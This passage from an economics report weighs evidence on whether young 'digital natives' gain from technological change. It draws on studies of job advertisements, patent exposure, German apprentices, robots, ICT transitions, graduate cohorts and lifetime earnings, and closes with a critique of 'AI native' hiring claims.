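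Deming and Noray also studied earlier decades using classified advertisements in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. Skill demands in technical jobs changed much faster in the 1980s than in the late 1970s, then slowed again in the 1990s. The pay of technical workers aged 23 to 26, relative to that of older ones, rose and fell with the pace of this change.

| Period | Extra advantage of young technical workers over those aged 27 to 50 |
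|---|---|
| 1974–78 | close to 0 |
| 1979–83 | 18% |
| 1983–88 | 24% |
| 1989–93 | 16% |
| 1994–98 | 8% |

Young workers in other jobs saw no such pattern. The young workers who did best, from 1983 to 1988, were born between 1957 and 1965, and few of them can have had a computer at home as children. They had an advantage because technology was changing quickly when they left college, which is some of the best evidence against the idea that digital natives are special.

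### Other explanations for the falling premium

Some of the fall may be a cohort effect. The 50-year-olds in the sample graduated in the 1980s and the 24-year-olds around 2010. If technical degrees improved in between, the young would have a larger advantage even if nobody's skills had lost value. *Golden Ages* (2020), a comparison of China and the United States, shows how large this effect can be. The age at which people earned most stayed between 45 and 50 in the United States but fell from 55 to 35 in China, because each generation there was so much more productive than the last. Better training for recent graduates is also part of what makes older skills obsolete, so the two explanations overlap. But because the figures compare different cohorts, they can't show how much any one person's advantage shrank.

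People who leave technical jobs may also differ from those who stay. If the best engineers become managers, the average pay of the remaining engineers will grow slowly even if everyone's skills keep their value. Deming and Noray find that high scorers do leave, so this is a serious possibility. It could explain much of the decline within technical jobs, but less of the decline for computer science and engineering majors, because those figures include graduates who became managers.

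Graduates in other fields may start more slowly. A computer science degree prepares people for a particular job, while a history graduate may take several years to find a suitable career, and many biology graduates first continue studying. The earnings gap would then narrow without any change in technology. Deming and Noray cite research by Hanushek and colleagues, who found that countries emphasising apprenticeships have lower unemployment among the young but higher unemployment later in life. They also tested the effect of graduate school and part-time work by making pessimistic assumptions about the missing earnings. The decline for computing and engineering majors shrank somewhat but did not disappear, while the result for business majors was less certain.

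None of these explanations easily accounts for the 1980s, when young technical workers gained ground just as skill demands began changing faster. A surge in demand for workers could explain their gains, because employers who are short of staff often raise pay for new recruits before raising it for everyone else. Young technical workers also did very well from 1999 to 2003, during the internet boom. The advertisements don't cover 2000 to 2007, so Deming and Noray couldn't check whether skills were changing unusually fast then too.

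Workers may not lose much even when a skill clearly becomes obsolete. Deming and Noray cite a 2019 study by Horton and Tambe of what happened when Apple announced that it would no longer support Flash. Demand for Flash skills quickly collapsed, but the programmers' wages did not suffer, because they soon learned other technical skills. Much of what they already knew about programming still applied.

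## Who gains and who loses when technology changes an occupation

Job advertisements can't show whether most workers fare as well as the Flash programmers, because they describe what employers want, not what happens to people already in the job. To find out, economists need records that follow the same people before and after a technology arrives, and a way to tell which technologies affect which jobs.

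In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, revised November 2025), a study of the United States, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues distinguish labour-saving technology, which does a task in place of a worker, from labour-augmenting technology, which helps a worker do it. An automatic payment machine in a car park does the attendant's job, while a program that estimates building costs helps an architect.

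### Matching patents to jobs

Kogan and colleagues used GPT-4, an AI language model, to label job tasks as routine or non-routine. The tasks came from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an American catalogue of the tasks in each job. A task is routine if someone could write it down as repeatable instructions for a machine. GPT-4 labelled about 62% of tasks as routine, and the results agreed closely with an older measure of how routine each occupation is.

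They then identified breakthrough patents, which differ from the patents before them and resemble the ones that follow. To compare a patent with an occupation, they turned both texts into lists of numbers, calculated so that texts about similar things have similar lists. They ignored all but the closest fifth of the matches and scored the rest from 0 to 1. Finally, they assigned each patent to the industry of the firm that owned it. The occupation's exposure to labour-saving technology in that industry and year is

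*R* × ln(1 + *S*)

where *R* is the routine share of the occupation's tasks and *S* is the sum of the similarity scores between those tasks and the industry's new breakthrough patents. The formula for labour-augmenting technology is the same, but with non-routine tasks. Suppose that 80% of a clerk's tasks are routine and that the scores add up to 3 for routine tasks and 1 for the others. The clerk's exposure is 0.8 × ln 4, or 1.11, to labour-saving technology and 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.14, to labour-augmenting technology.

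Many of the matches between patents and occupations look sensible. A patent for handling medical savings accounts most closely matched the routine work of insurance claims clerks. A patent for copying DNA counted as labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians. Patents related to the routine work of order clerks surged in the 1990s with the rise of online shopping, and the clerks' hourly wages then fell by about 20% relative to those of other clerical workers.

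The method has three weaknesses. Some patents resemble both kinds of task. A patent for an automated loan-processing system, for example, matches both the routine and the non-routine work of loan officers. The date of a patent is only a rough guide to when firms began using the technology. Finally, the method assumes that technology replaces people in routine tasks and assists them in the rest. Employment fell in occupations with high exposure to labour-saving technology and rose in those with high exposure to labour-augmenting technology, which supports this assumption.

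### What American earnings records show

Kogan and colleagues linked Social Security earnings records from 1978 to 2016 with survey answers about people's occupations. They compared workers of the same age with similar past earnings but different exposure. Some worked in the same industry but in different occupations, and others had the same occupation in different industries. The table shows the effect of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile.

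| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the occupation, over ten years | −3.9% | +8.3% |
| Average pay in the occupation, over ten years | −0.7% | +0.8%, possibly due to chance |
| Incumbents' earnings, over five years | −2.1% | −1.3% |
| Entrants' earnings relative to similar incumbents | no clear change | +4.1% |

Labour-augmenting technology hardly changed average pay, but incumbents' pay fell and entrants' pay rose.

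The average losses were modest. For comparison, Kogan and colleagues note that average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession. But some workers lost far more. About 17% of workers left their employer within five years and suffered a sharp fall in earnings, which Kogan and colleagues treat as a sign of job loss. The typical worker in this group earned about half as much as before. High exposure to labour-saving technology raised the chance of such a job loss by 1.1 percentage points, enough to explain about half of the average fall in earnings.

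| Incumbents | Effect of labour-saving technology on earnings | Effect of labour-augmenting technology on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 35 | −2.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 35 to 45 | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Aged 45 to 55 | −2.8% | −1.8% |
| Lowest-paid quarter of those in the same job | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| Highest-paid 5% of those in the same job | −2.6% | −4.6% |

Labour-saving technology lowered pay at every age. In one of Kogan and colleagues' two main sets of estimates, the oldest group lost 1.1 points more than the youngest, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Their claim that the effect was essentially unrelated to age is therefore a little too strong.

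Labour-augmenting technology had no effect on the youngest workers already in an occupation and lowered the pay of those over 35. People who earned much more than others in the same occupation and industry lost the most, probably because they were the most skilled with the existing technology. High exposure raised their chance of losing their job by 3.8 percentage points. White-collar workers accounted for most of the losses, while workers whose jobs mainly involve dealing with people were hardly affected. These findings fit the theory of vintage-specific human capital.

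These findings can be explained without digital natives. Most of the 25-to-35-year-olds in these records were born before 1980. Being young protected those already in the occupation from a loss, but labour-augmenting technology did not raise their pay.

The 4.1% gain went to entrants, who in this study were not necessarily young. Kogan and colleagues defined entrants as people over 25 who had moved in from another industry, and compared them with incumbents of the same age, sex, education and relative pay, so youth can't explain the gain.

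The estimate for entrants is less reliable than the others. It comes from about 57,500 observations, compared with 1.2 million for incumbents, and people tend to change industries when they have a good offer. But this tendency should also have raised the pay of people entering jobs with labour-saving technology, and they gained nothing. Some entrants may also have learned the new technology doing the same job in another industry, in which case their advantage came from experience.

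Inventors might also target occupations where pay is about to fall anyway. To deal with this, Kogan and colleagues predicted each occupation's exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology. The average loss from labour-augmenting technology was about the same size (1.2%), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The differences by age and relative pay were still clear, so the evidence that older and better-paid incumbents lose more than their colleagues is stronger than the evidence that incumbents lose on average.

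These losses are also measured relative to workers whose tasks were less affected. Productivity and pay both rose in industries where technology advanced faster. Working in an industry one standard deviation above average in exposure raised five-year earnings by about 2.5%, apart from any effect on workers' own tasks. Some incumbents may therefore have been better off than without the technology, even though they fell behind their colleagues.

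### Apprentices and computer-controlled machine tools

A training reform in Germany provides a sharper test because we know when it changed what young people learned. About two-thirds of German workers learn their trade as apprentices, following a legally binding curriculum for their occupation. Until the late 1980s, apprentice machinists learned to drill, turn or mill metal on manual machines. Computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which follow a program and combine these jobs, were then spreading through German factories. In 1987 the government introduced a curriculum that required at least eight weeks of CNC programming and 26 weeks on non-manual machines. The first machinists trained under it started work in 1991.

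Janssen and Mohrenweiser (2018), in *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change*, compared 9,075 machinists who had finished the old training between 1984 and 1989 with 10,846 mechanics who trained in the same firms at the same time but assembled metal parts and did not use CNC machines. The two groups earned almost the same until 1991. The machinists then fell behind and had not caught up by 2010.

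| Outcome for incumbent machinists after 1991 | Difference from the mechanics |
|---|---|
| Daily pay | 3.7% lower |
| Still in the occupation they trained for | 10 points less likely |
| Still in that occupation, among those who stayed with the firm that trained them | 8 points less likely |
| Working in the metal industry | 4 points less likely |
| Working in a low-wage service job | 2 points more likely |
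| Qualified as a master craftsman or technician | 5 points less likely |

The last row matters because German firms usually require one of these qualifications for promotion to foreman, and only about 16% of the incumbent machinists ever obtained one.

Most of these incumbents had started skilled work at about 21, so they were still in their twenties when the first CNC-trained machinists arrived. The newcomers were only a few years younger and had grown up with much the same technology. The difference between the two groups was their training curriculum. Machinists who trained after the reform did not fall behind the mechanics.

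Plausible estimates of the effect vary widely. When Janssen and Mohrenweiser allowed pay in the two occupations to follow separate trends, the gap shrank from 3.7% to 1.4%. They argue, reasonably, that this adjustment removes part of the real effect, because missed promotions lower pay more and more over time. The CNC machines also spread at about the same time as the new graduates arrived, so the study can't fully separate competition from the graduates from the decline of manual work.

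It is puzzling that workers with nearly 40 years of work ahead of them did not learn CNC. Their lost earnings up to 2010 were worth about 68% of a year's pay. An eight-week programming course taken without pay would have cost them about 15%, so it would have been well worth taking if it had removed the whole loss. Training in all the new requirements would have taken 34 weeks and cost about 65%, and hardly anyone would have gained. Janssen and Mohrenweiser suggest that existing workers could not afford the training, or that firms found it cheaper to hire graduates who were already trained.

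The pattern extends beyond machinists. *Expertise at Work* (Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage, 2025) links changes in five decades of German training curricula to breakthrough technologies. In an earlier version of the study, Lipowski, Salomons and Zierahn (2025) reported that workers with updated training earned more than workers with outdated skills, while older incumbents' pay fell.

### Software and workers over 50

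Barth, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Twisting the demand curve*, linked American firms' investment in software to their employees' earnings from 2002 to 2014, when some young workers were digital natives by the usual definition. Workers earned more when their firm had more software, but the gain shrank after age 50 and was about zero beyond 65. Older workers therefore gained less than younger ones, but on average they did not lose.

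In a 2020 version of their paper, Barth and colleagues describe two opposing expectations. One, close to the digital native thesis, is that people who grew up with the latest phones and games will be better with new software. The other is that software is now so easy to use that knowledge of the business matters more, which favours experienced workers. The results don't fully support either. Pay gains from software declined only after age 50, which does not suggest an advantage for the generation born after 1980. Workers in their twenties were also over-represented in the firms with the least software per worker, and workers aged 35 to 49 in those with the most. This may only be because shops and restaurants hire many young people and buy little software.

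Weak power to bargain for a share of the profits is unlikely to explain why older workers gained less. Barth and colleagues found that the effect of other equipment, such as machinery, on pay grew after the age of 50.

The two studies follow different people, so the finding that older workers did not lose need not contradict the losses in the Social Security records. Barth and colleagues compared workers' pay over time while they stayed in the same job. Kogan and colleagues also counted workers who left, who suffered much of the loss. Software could therefore raise the pay of 55-year-olds who keep their jobs while making others of the same age more likely to lose theirs. The software figures also cover only the spending that firms treat as investment, about a third of the national total, and much of that goes to large custom systems, not everyday office programs.

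### When openings disappear

The mechanical telephone switch was a labour-saving technology that displaced young incumbents. In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2020), in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, compared cities that changed over at different times. Operators who lost their work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations ten years later, or to have stopped working. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as before, because other kinds of work grew, including secretarial and restaurant jobs. These newcomers did better than the incumbents because they had never invested in the old technology, not because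 they were more skilled with the new one.

Industrial robots in Germany had the opposite effect. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that factory workers already employed in places with more robots were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role, and that their earnings rose. Manufacturing employment fell because firms hired fewer young people, but new service jobs offset the loss. In the 1990s and 2000s, a young German who had grown up with computers was therefore at a disadvantage compared with a 45-year-old who already had a factory job.

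Results for Europe as a whole depend on the technology and the worker's sex. *The impact of ICT and robots on labour market outcomes* (Albinowski and Lewandowski, 2022) covers 14 countries from 2010 to 2018. It measures how each group of workers' share of jobs and pay in an industry changed as the industry acquired more robots or more information and communication technology (ICT), such as computers and software.

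- More ICT raised the shares of women aged 20 to 49 and lowered those of women aged 60 and over and men aged 30 to 59.
- More robots lowered the shares of men aged 20 to 49, especially in routine manual jobs, but not those of men aged 50 and over.

ICT had much more influence than robots overall. The losses of women over 60 were largest in office and professional jobs, where their ICT skills were relatively weak. Of all the results, this one best fits the popular view of age and technology. But if growing up with computers were what mattered, young men should have gained from ICT as young women did, and Albinowski and Lewandowski report no such gain. They also measure outcomes as shares, so a group's share can fall even if none of its members loses a job.

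### What decides which age group loses

Who gains and who loses depends first on whether a technology replaces workers or assists them. In Kogan and colleagues' model, the pay for a task depends on how easily firms can use machines instead of people (ν) and how much more of the task customers want when it becomes cheaper (ψ). If ν is larger than ψ, firms replace people faster than demand grows, and pay falls. Kogan and colleagues can reproduce their results with ψ at 1.2 and ν at 1.7 for routine tasks and 0.9 for non-routine ones, so pay falls for routine tasks and rises for non-routine ones.

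Incumbents can lose even when the pay for a task rises, because a new tool also makes some of their skill useless. The model includes this as a deduction from each incumbent's earnings growth, equal to

(β + ω × *s*) × exposure

where *s* is how far the worker's skill with the old technology is above the average for the occupation, β is the loss that all incumbents share, and ω is the extra penalty for expertise. Newcomers face no deduction. Young incumbents have usually built up less expertise, so their deduction is small. Age matters in this model only because it goes with expertise.

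How entrants learn the job also matters. The German machinists lost ground once a curriculum provided a steady supply of people who knew the new machines. Employers may prefer to train young people because an apprentice's time costs less than a skilled worker's. *No Teens, No Tech* (Lipowski, 2024) found that when a 2001 education reform reduced the number of German trainees, firms invested less in technology instead of buying the same machines and retraining incumbents. Young people are therefore valuable to firms that adopt new technology, but the reason is the cost of training, so this is not evidence that they have a special talent for it.

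Job protection affects who loses when a technology replaces workers. A factory with 100 workers might need only 90 after installing robots. If five people leave or retire each year, it can reach 90 in two years by hiring nobody. Every incumbent who wants to stay keeps a job, and young people lose ten openings. If the factory can dismiss workers easily, it may lay off ten at once and keep hiring five a year, so the incumbents lose instead. Strong job protection is therefore a plausible reason why robots hurt young Germans more than older ones. The same pattern doesn't hold throughout Europe, since Kogan and colleagues cite European studies in which automation hurt production workers, particularly older ones.

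Job protection also affects how workers lose earnings. German law generally forbids firms to demote workers to lower-paid jobs but does not guarantee raises. The incumbent machinists were at most two percentage points more likely to be unemployed at some point in a year, and only for a short time after 1991. About three-quarters of their lost earnings came from lower daily pay. In the United States, where firms can dismiss workers more easily, about half of the loss from labour-saving technology came from people losing their jobs.

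## How people who started work during computerization fared

People can also gain from a technology by moving into occupations that it expands, but records of people already in an occupation don't capture this. If young people made most of these moves after 1980, the cohorts who started work then had an advantage over older workers, though not necessarily because they grew up with computers.

### Who moved into the growing occupations

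Electricity and assembly lines expanded factory work in the United States after 1900, and computers and other information and communication technology (ICT) expanded a different set of occupations after 1980. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, used census records of men aged 16 to 64 to compare who filled the new jobs in each period. They measured the ICT exposure of 310 occupations by how much the industries that employed each occupation's workers in 1980 spent on things like software and telecommunications. For the earlier period, they measured exposure by the share of an occupation's workers who were in manufacturing in 1900.

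The table shows how much more employment grew in occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher. The estimates are differences in the natural logarithm of employment, with the equivalent percentages in brackets.

| Men whose employment grew | ICT, from 1980 | Manufacturing, from 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| All, after 20 years | 0.040 (4%), possibly due to chance | 0.153 (17%) |
| All, after about 40 years | 0.099 (10%) | 0.190 (21%) |
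| Aged 16 to 29, after about 40 years | 0.141 (15%) | 0.205 (23%) |
| Aged 30 to 64, after about 40 years | 0.062 (6%), possibly due to chance | 0.169 (18%) |

The paper's text gives the overall effects as 0.1% and 0.2%, but these appear to be the logarithmic figures with a percent sign added.

After 1980, the response of younger men was 124% larger than that of older men, compared with 21% larger after 1900. Older men clearly lagged behind, but the estimate for them is consistent with anything from no growth to growth of about 14%. Adão and colleagues' conclusion that young people entirely drove the shift into ICT-intensive work is therefore too strong.

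The 40-year figures also don't compare entrants with the incumbents of 1980, because even the oldest men counted in 2019, aged 64, were only 25 in 1980. A second test in the paper follows people born in the same year from one decade to the next. If a technology attracts workers of all ages, the share of each birth cohort in the most exposed quarter of occupations should rise at about the same time. Such common movements explained 64% of the variation in the manufacturing period and only 3% in the ICT period. Some of the remaining variation arises because people change occupations as they get older. When Adão and colleagues allowed each cohort its own steady trend, the unexplained share was still 62% for ICT, compared with 8% for manufacturing.

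The ten occupations ranked as most exposed to ICT include schoolteachers, insurance adjusters, clergy and hairdressers but no programmers, because the measure reflects what whole industries buy. The result doesn't depend on this list. Ranking occupations instead by how much analytical work they involve, which puts chemical engineers and chemists near the top, gives a larger gap between younger and older men. Leaving out women is a more serious limitation, because American women were more likely than men to use computers at work.

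Other rich countries show a similar age pattern. In all 17 that Adão and colleagues examined, mostly between 1997 and 2017, the share of men working as managers, professionals or technicians grew faster among those under 40 than among those over 40.

### Why older workers did not follow

Relative pay in the exposed occupations rose quickly in the 1980s, but relative employment hardly changed until after 2000, when the extra pay was already shrinking. If ICT had spread slowly, pay and employment would have risen slowly together. Adão and colleagues infer that employers wanted more of these workers from the start and that it took two decades for enough people to enter the occupations.

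Their explanation is skill specificity, meaning how far the skills that a new technology needs differ from those most workers already have. They measured it by comparing how much manual, routine and analytical work different occupations involve. The distance between two occupations is

the sum, over the three kinds of task, of *x* × ln(*x* / *y*)

where *x* is the task's share of the work in the first occupation and *y* its share in the second. Two occupations with the same mix have a distance of zero. The shares below are invented.

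| Move | Manual, routine and analytical shares before | Shares after | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm labourer to factory hand | 60%, 30%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.09 |
| Filing clerk to teacher | 20%, 60%, 20% | 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.55 |

Occupations with high ICT exposure in 1980 tended to require skills further from those used in the rest of the economy, while occupations with high manufacturing exposure in 1900 did not. For example, a clerk who became a teacher in 1985 would have needed to learn most of the job from scratch, but a farm labourer who took a factory job in 1910 would have found much of the work familiar. An occupation at an average skill distance from the others grew by about 13% more if its ICT exposure was one standard deviation higher. The gain was under 5% if its skill distance was also one standard deviation above average. Pay responded more strongly to ICT exposure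 in the more distant occupations, as we would expect if few outsiders could do the work.

These estimates are fairly imprecise, and the link between ICT exposure and distance falls just short of statistical significance. Describing a job by three kinds of task is also crude, and Adão and colleagues had to use a 1977 catalogue to describe the work of 1900.

They then built a model in which each entry cohort's supply of labour to the improved occupations changes by

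η × ω + ψ × *q*

where ω is the rise in relative pay in those occupations now, and *q* is the discounted sum of the pay rises that a cohort can expect from the year it starts work. The first term applies to everyone, whatever their age. The short-run elasticity η is low when skills are specific, because a pay rise then persuades few people to move. The second term is fixed when a cohort enters the labour market and stays with it for life. It reflects choices such as what to study, and ψ measures how strongly those choices respond to expected pay.

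If relative pay in the improved occupations rises by 4% and η is 3, every cohort supplies 12% more labour to them through the first term alone. If η is zero, nobody already working moves, and only new entrants can fill the jobs. Adão and colleagues set η at zero for the ICT period and assumed that 1 in 36 workers leaves and is replaced each year. At that rate, 43% of the workforce is new after 20 years and 67% after 40, so the change takes decades even if every entrant responds at once. They calculated that people already working in 1980 could expect to miss about half of the full adjustment during their careers.

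When incumbents stay in their occupations, pay in the growing occupations rises further and stays high for longer, which gives entrants a stronger reason to train for them. Young people therefore lead partly because older people don't compete with them for these jobs, whereas the digital native thesis attributes their lead to a talent they already have.

Adão and colleagues chose η to match how little older workers moved, so the model's good fit there isn't independent evidence. The model is more useful for testing other explanations. Schooling was cheaper in the early twentieth century, for example, but this would have helped young people enter factory work without explaining why men over 30 did too. High moving costs can't easily explain the difference between the two periods either, because many who took factory jobs had to leave farms for cities. Adão and colleagues acknowledge that they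 don't know whether task distance accounts for all of the difference.

### Computer use and training

The timing of the shift into ICT-intensive work could also fit the digital native thesis. Employment in the exposed occupations began to grow after 2000, just as the first people born after 1980 started their careers. A supporter could say that employers had waited twenty years for a generation with the right skills.

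If young people adapted better to computers, older people in the same occupations should have used them less. In a 2012 German survey, workers in 85 occupations reported whether they used computers and the internet intensively. Use was much higher in occupations with more analytical work. But when Adão and colleagues compared occupations with similar amounts of such work, workers under and over 40 reported about the same use.

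This is evidence that older workers could do these jobs, though it doesn't show that they used computers as well as younger workers did. Those who had struggled with computers may also have left before 2012. The pay data also suggest that older workers could do the work. ICT exposure raised the pay of younger and older American men by similar amounts, and in the ranking by analytical work, older men's pay rose more. If employers had valued young workers' fluency with computers, they should have paid extra for it. But pay is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large supply of young entrants could have held down their pay even if they were more productive.

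Young people seem to have gained the necessary skills largely through training. In *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, an earlier version of the research, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2020) followed men in 120 West German occupations from 1995. The table shows how much faster an occupation grew for each extra 10 percentage points of working time spent on analysis or on dealing with people.

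| Group | Extra growth, 1995–2000 | Extra growth, 1995–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers born after 1960 | 7% | 21% |
| Older workers | 1% | 9% |
| Trainees | 4% | 24% |

By 2014, the number of trainees, who were 21 years old on average, had shifted towards analytical occupations about as strongly as the employment of younger workers had. Salomons and colleagues found that German training curricula added digital and social skills as technology advanced. Trainees could therefore learn what the jobs required whether or not they had grown up with a computer.

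The figures show how young people entered these occupations, but not why. People comfortable with computers may have been more willing to train for office work. But a large age gap had already opened by 2000, when Germans born in 1980 were only 20 and most of the younger workers in the sample had been born in the 1960s and 1970s. The older workers in this study also moved towards analytical occupations, but more slowly, so their skills can't have been as immobile as in the American model.

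The German study also tested the effect of broadband internet separately. Broadband reached some districts later than others because of how the old telephone network had been built, which was unrelated to the local job market. Adão and colleagues compared early and late districts and found that analytical occupations grew after broadband arrived, starting in 2005. The growth was clear among younger workers but too small among older ones to distinguish from chance. "Younger" again meant born after 1960, so many of the people who gained were in their forties.

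### The first digital natives at work

A graduate born in 1980 would typically have started work in about 2002, when prospects for new American graduates were already getting worse. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2014), in *The Declining Fortunes of the Young since 2000*, tracked the share of graduates in cognitive jobs, which consist mainly of thinking and solving problems. During the 1990s, each new cohort was more likely than the last to hold such a job, both at the start and later in its career. After 2000, each new cohort was less likely than the last to start in a cognitive job and moved into them more slowly. Pay followed a similar pattern.

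The entrants who did best in this comparison were therefore born mainly between the late 1960s and the late 1970s and went to school before the web existed. Digital natives had more computer experience when they started work but did worse.

This can be true despite the finding that young men increasingly filled ICT-intensive occupations after 2000, if the number of graduates is rising. Suppose 27 of every 100 young people have degrees and 70% of those graduates get cognitive jobs, which makes 19 people. If 48 have degrees and only 60% of them get such jobs, the number rises to 29, so young people fill more of the jobs even though each graduate is less likely to get one.

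Beaudry, Green and Sand (2013), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, blame a fall in demand for skilled workers. Their model treats cognitive work as something firms accumulate, so demand can fall once they have enough. A company might need 50 people to design and install a computer system but only 20 to run it afterwards. Demand for skilled workers would then surge while firms computerized and drop once they finished. In their account, graduates who could not find cognitive jobs took jobs that people without degrees used to do, and pushed some of those people out of work.

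A larger supply of graduates could have had some of the same effects. Dabla-Norris, Pizzinelli and Rappaport (2019), in *Job Polarization and the Declining Fortunes of the Young*, found that the rising share of graduates accounted for most of the decline in routine jobs in the United Kingdom. British graduates became less likely to work in management, professional or similar jobs between 2001 and 2018, as in the United States. Economists often take a fall in both pay and employment as a sign of weaker demand, because extra supply alone should lower pay and raise employment. This sign is less reliable when universities expand, because admitting more students of average ability may worsen the typical graduate's prospects even if employers want skilled workers as much as before.

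The recession that began at the end of 2007 came too late to have started the decline. Rothstein (2020), in *The Lost Generation?*, studied American graduates aged 22 to 40 from 1979 to 2019 and tried to separate the effects of age, year and entry cohort. Because data alone can't identify all three trends, he assumed that the 1984 and 2000 entry cohorts were equally likely to have a job, other things being equal, and looked for departures from that trend. This assumption doesn't affect when the trend changes. Employment began to fall below the trend with people who entered the labor market in about 2004 or 2005, and the cohorts that entered in the late 2010s were nearly five percentage points below it.

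Starting a career when unemployment is high has lasting effects. Rothstein found that graduates who entered when unemployment was one percentage point higher earned about 1.1% less at ages 22 and 23. The pay loss faded by their early thirties, but they remained less likely to have a job throughout the ages he studied. These effects explain all of the dip in pay for people who entered during the recession, but only about half of the fall in employment among those who entered between 2009 and 2012. They can't explain why graduates who entered in 2015 or later, when jobs were plentiful, were even less likely to be employed.

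Rothstein doubts that weaker demand for cognitive skill explains why fewer new graduates found work, because it should have hurt mid-career graduates as much. He thinks a labour market that favours people who already have jobs fits the evidence better. But these explanations can overlap, since a firm that needs fewer analysts may keep the ones it has and stop recruiting, just as German factories with robots cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people. Graduates who entered work after 2011 earned at least as much as the earlier trend predicted, which is evidence against a lasting fall in demand. Rothstein treats this result cautiously, because pay data cover only people with jobs, and those who find work when fewer graduates do may be unusually able.

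The most plausible explanation is that demand for new graduates stopped growing as fast as their numbers in the early 2000s, and the recession then made things worse. In Britain, too, part of the slowdown in young workers' pay growth came before 2008. None of this suggests that growing up with computers harmed these cohorts. We can't tell whether they would have done even worse without computers, because nearly everyone in them had some experience of computers and there is no similar group to compare them with.

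Comparing people within a cohort is a better test. *The long-term effect of childhood exposure to technology using surrogates* (2022) compares children of different ages when their parents' exposure to technology changed, which removes fixed differences between families. Its results suggest that more exposure in childhood leads to higher income in adulthood. This is some of the best evidence for the digital native thesis, but it has two weaknesses. The study infers income later in adulthood from outcomes at ages 25 to 29. Exposure also depends on the parents, who may pass on an interest in programming or knowledge of well-paid technology jobs. If that explains the effect, the advantage is limited to certain families rather than shared by a whole generation.

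### Gains relative to elders and gains in pay

A cohort can get more than its share of jobs in growing occupations and still earn less than older cohorts did at the same age. In *Lifetime Earnings in the United States over Six Decades*, Guvenen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) used Social Security data from 1957 to 2013 on workers in commerce and industry, a group that excludes people working in hospitals, schools and government. They added up each person's earnings from age 25 to 55 and grouped people by the year they turned 25. The table shows median annual pay in 2013 dollars.

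| Group | Year of birth | Pay at 25 | Pay at 35 | Pay at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who turned 25 in 1967 | 1942 | $33,300 | $50,600 | $55,900 |
| Men who turned 25 in 1983 | 1958 | $29,000 | $42,400 | $54,100 |
| Men who turned 25 in 2011 | 1986 | $24,400 | – | – |
| Women who turned 25 in 1957 | 1932 | $14,500 | $18,500 | $26,600 |
| Women who turned 25 in 1983 | 1958 | $20,700 | $26,700 | $34,500 |

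Men who turned 25 in 1983 started their careers in the middle of computerization, when young technical workers were doing unusually well. Yet the typical one earned less at every age in the data than the typical man who had started 16 years earlier. His lifetime earnings were 10% lower, or 19% lower when adjusted with a price index that shows more inflation. Most of the loss came early in his career, and later raises didn't make up for it.

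Digital natives started out earning even less. The typical man who turned 25 in 2011 earned about 30% less at that age than one who turned 25 in 1969, and about the same as one who turned 25 in 1957. Longer education may account for some of the decline, since more people now have only just finished studying at 25. But total earnings between 25 and 35 also fell, and were 16% lower for men who turned 25 in 2003, the last group with complete figures for those ages, than for men who turned 25 in 1967.

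Women's lifetime earnings rose by between 22% and 33% from the 1967 group to the 1983 group, depending on the price index. Their earnings started from a very low level, and women in the 1983 group also worked for more years than those in the 1957 group. But typical pay for women aged 25 saw no lasting rise after the early 1970s. It was flat until 1997, rose briefly, and by 2011 was back at its 1979 level. The arrival of women who had grown up with computers therefore did not raise typical starting pay either.

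Guvenen and colleagues estimated that employers' health insurance and pension contributions offset at most $1,300 of the $4,400 drop in the typical man's annual pay between the 1967 and 1983 groups. They also found that men's lifetime earnings fell most where the cohorts entering work were large, which suggests that the baby boomers, born in the two decades after the Second World War, held down one another's pay. Computerization may have had little to do with the decline in the middle of the pay scale.

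It may have had more to do with gains among the highest earners. Between the same two groups, lifetime earnings fell by 16% for men at the 25th percentile but rose by 10% at the 90th and 17% at the 99th. *U.S. Long-Term Earnings Outcomes by Sex, Race, Ethnicity, and Place of Birth* (2021) found that men who started work in 2005 and 2009 had relatively unequal earnings from the start, and that the gaps persisted. Among men who started in 1998 and 2000, inequality grew gradually as they gained experience.

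In Britain, young people also lost ground to their elders. Dabla-Norris and colleagues found that the hourly pay gap between workers under 35 and older workers widened from £1.90 in 2001 to £3.10 in 2018, or from 17% to 27% of the younger group's average pay. Young people were better educated than before, which should have narrowed the gap. Women without degrees had the worst prospects. Dabla-Norris and colleagues projected that those born between 1990 and 1994 would earn 15% less over their lives than people born in the 1960s. This projection could easily be wrong because the women were still in their twenties, but growing up with the internet had not given them better-paid jobs than their elders.

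## Who uses generative AI and who works better with it

People now make the digital native claim about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request. They call the young "AI native", and some employers recruit on that basis. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would hire many new graduates because they are AI native, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI is wiping out entry-level jobs*. Recruiters in HCAMag's *AI is redefining entry-level roles* also think young workers who have grown up with AI tools have an advantage.

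Nobody who started work in 2026 grew up with generative AI. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when today's 22-year-old graduates were about 18, and older people could start using it on the same day. Children who were six that year won't leave university until about 2038. If new graduates are better with AI than older workers, it can't be because they grew up with it, though they may have had more practice from using it for coursework.

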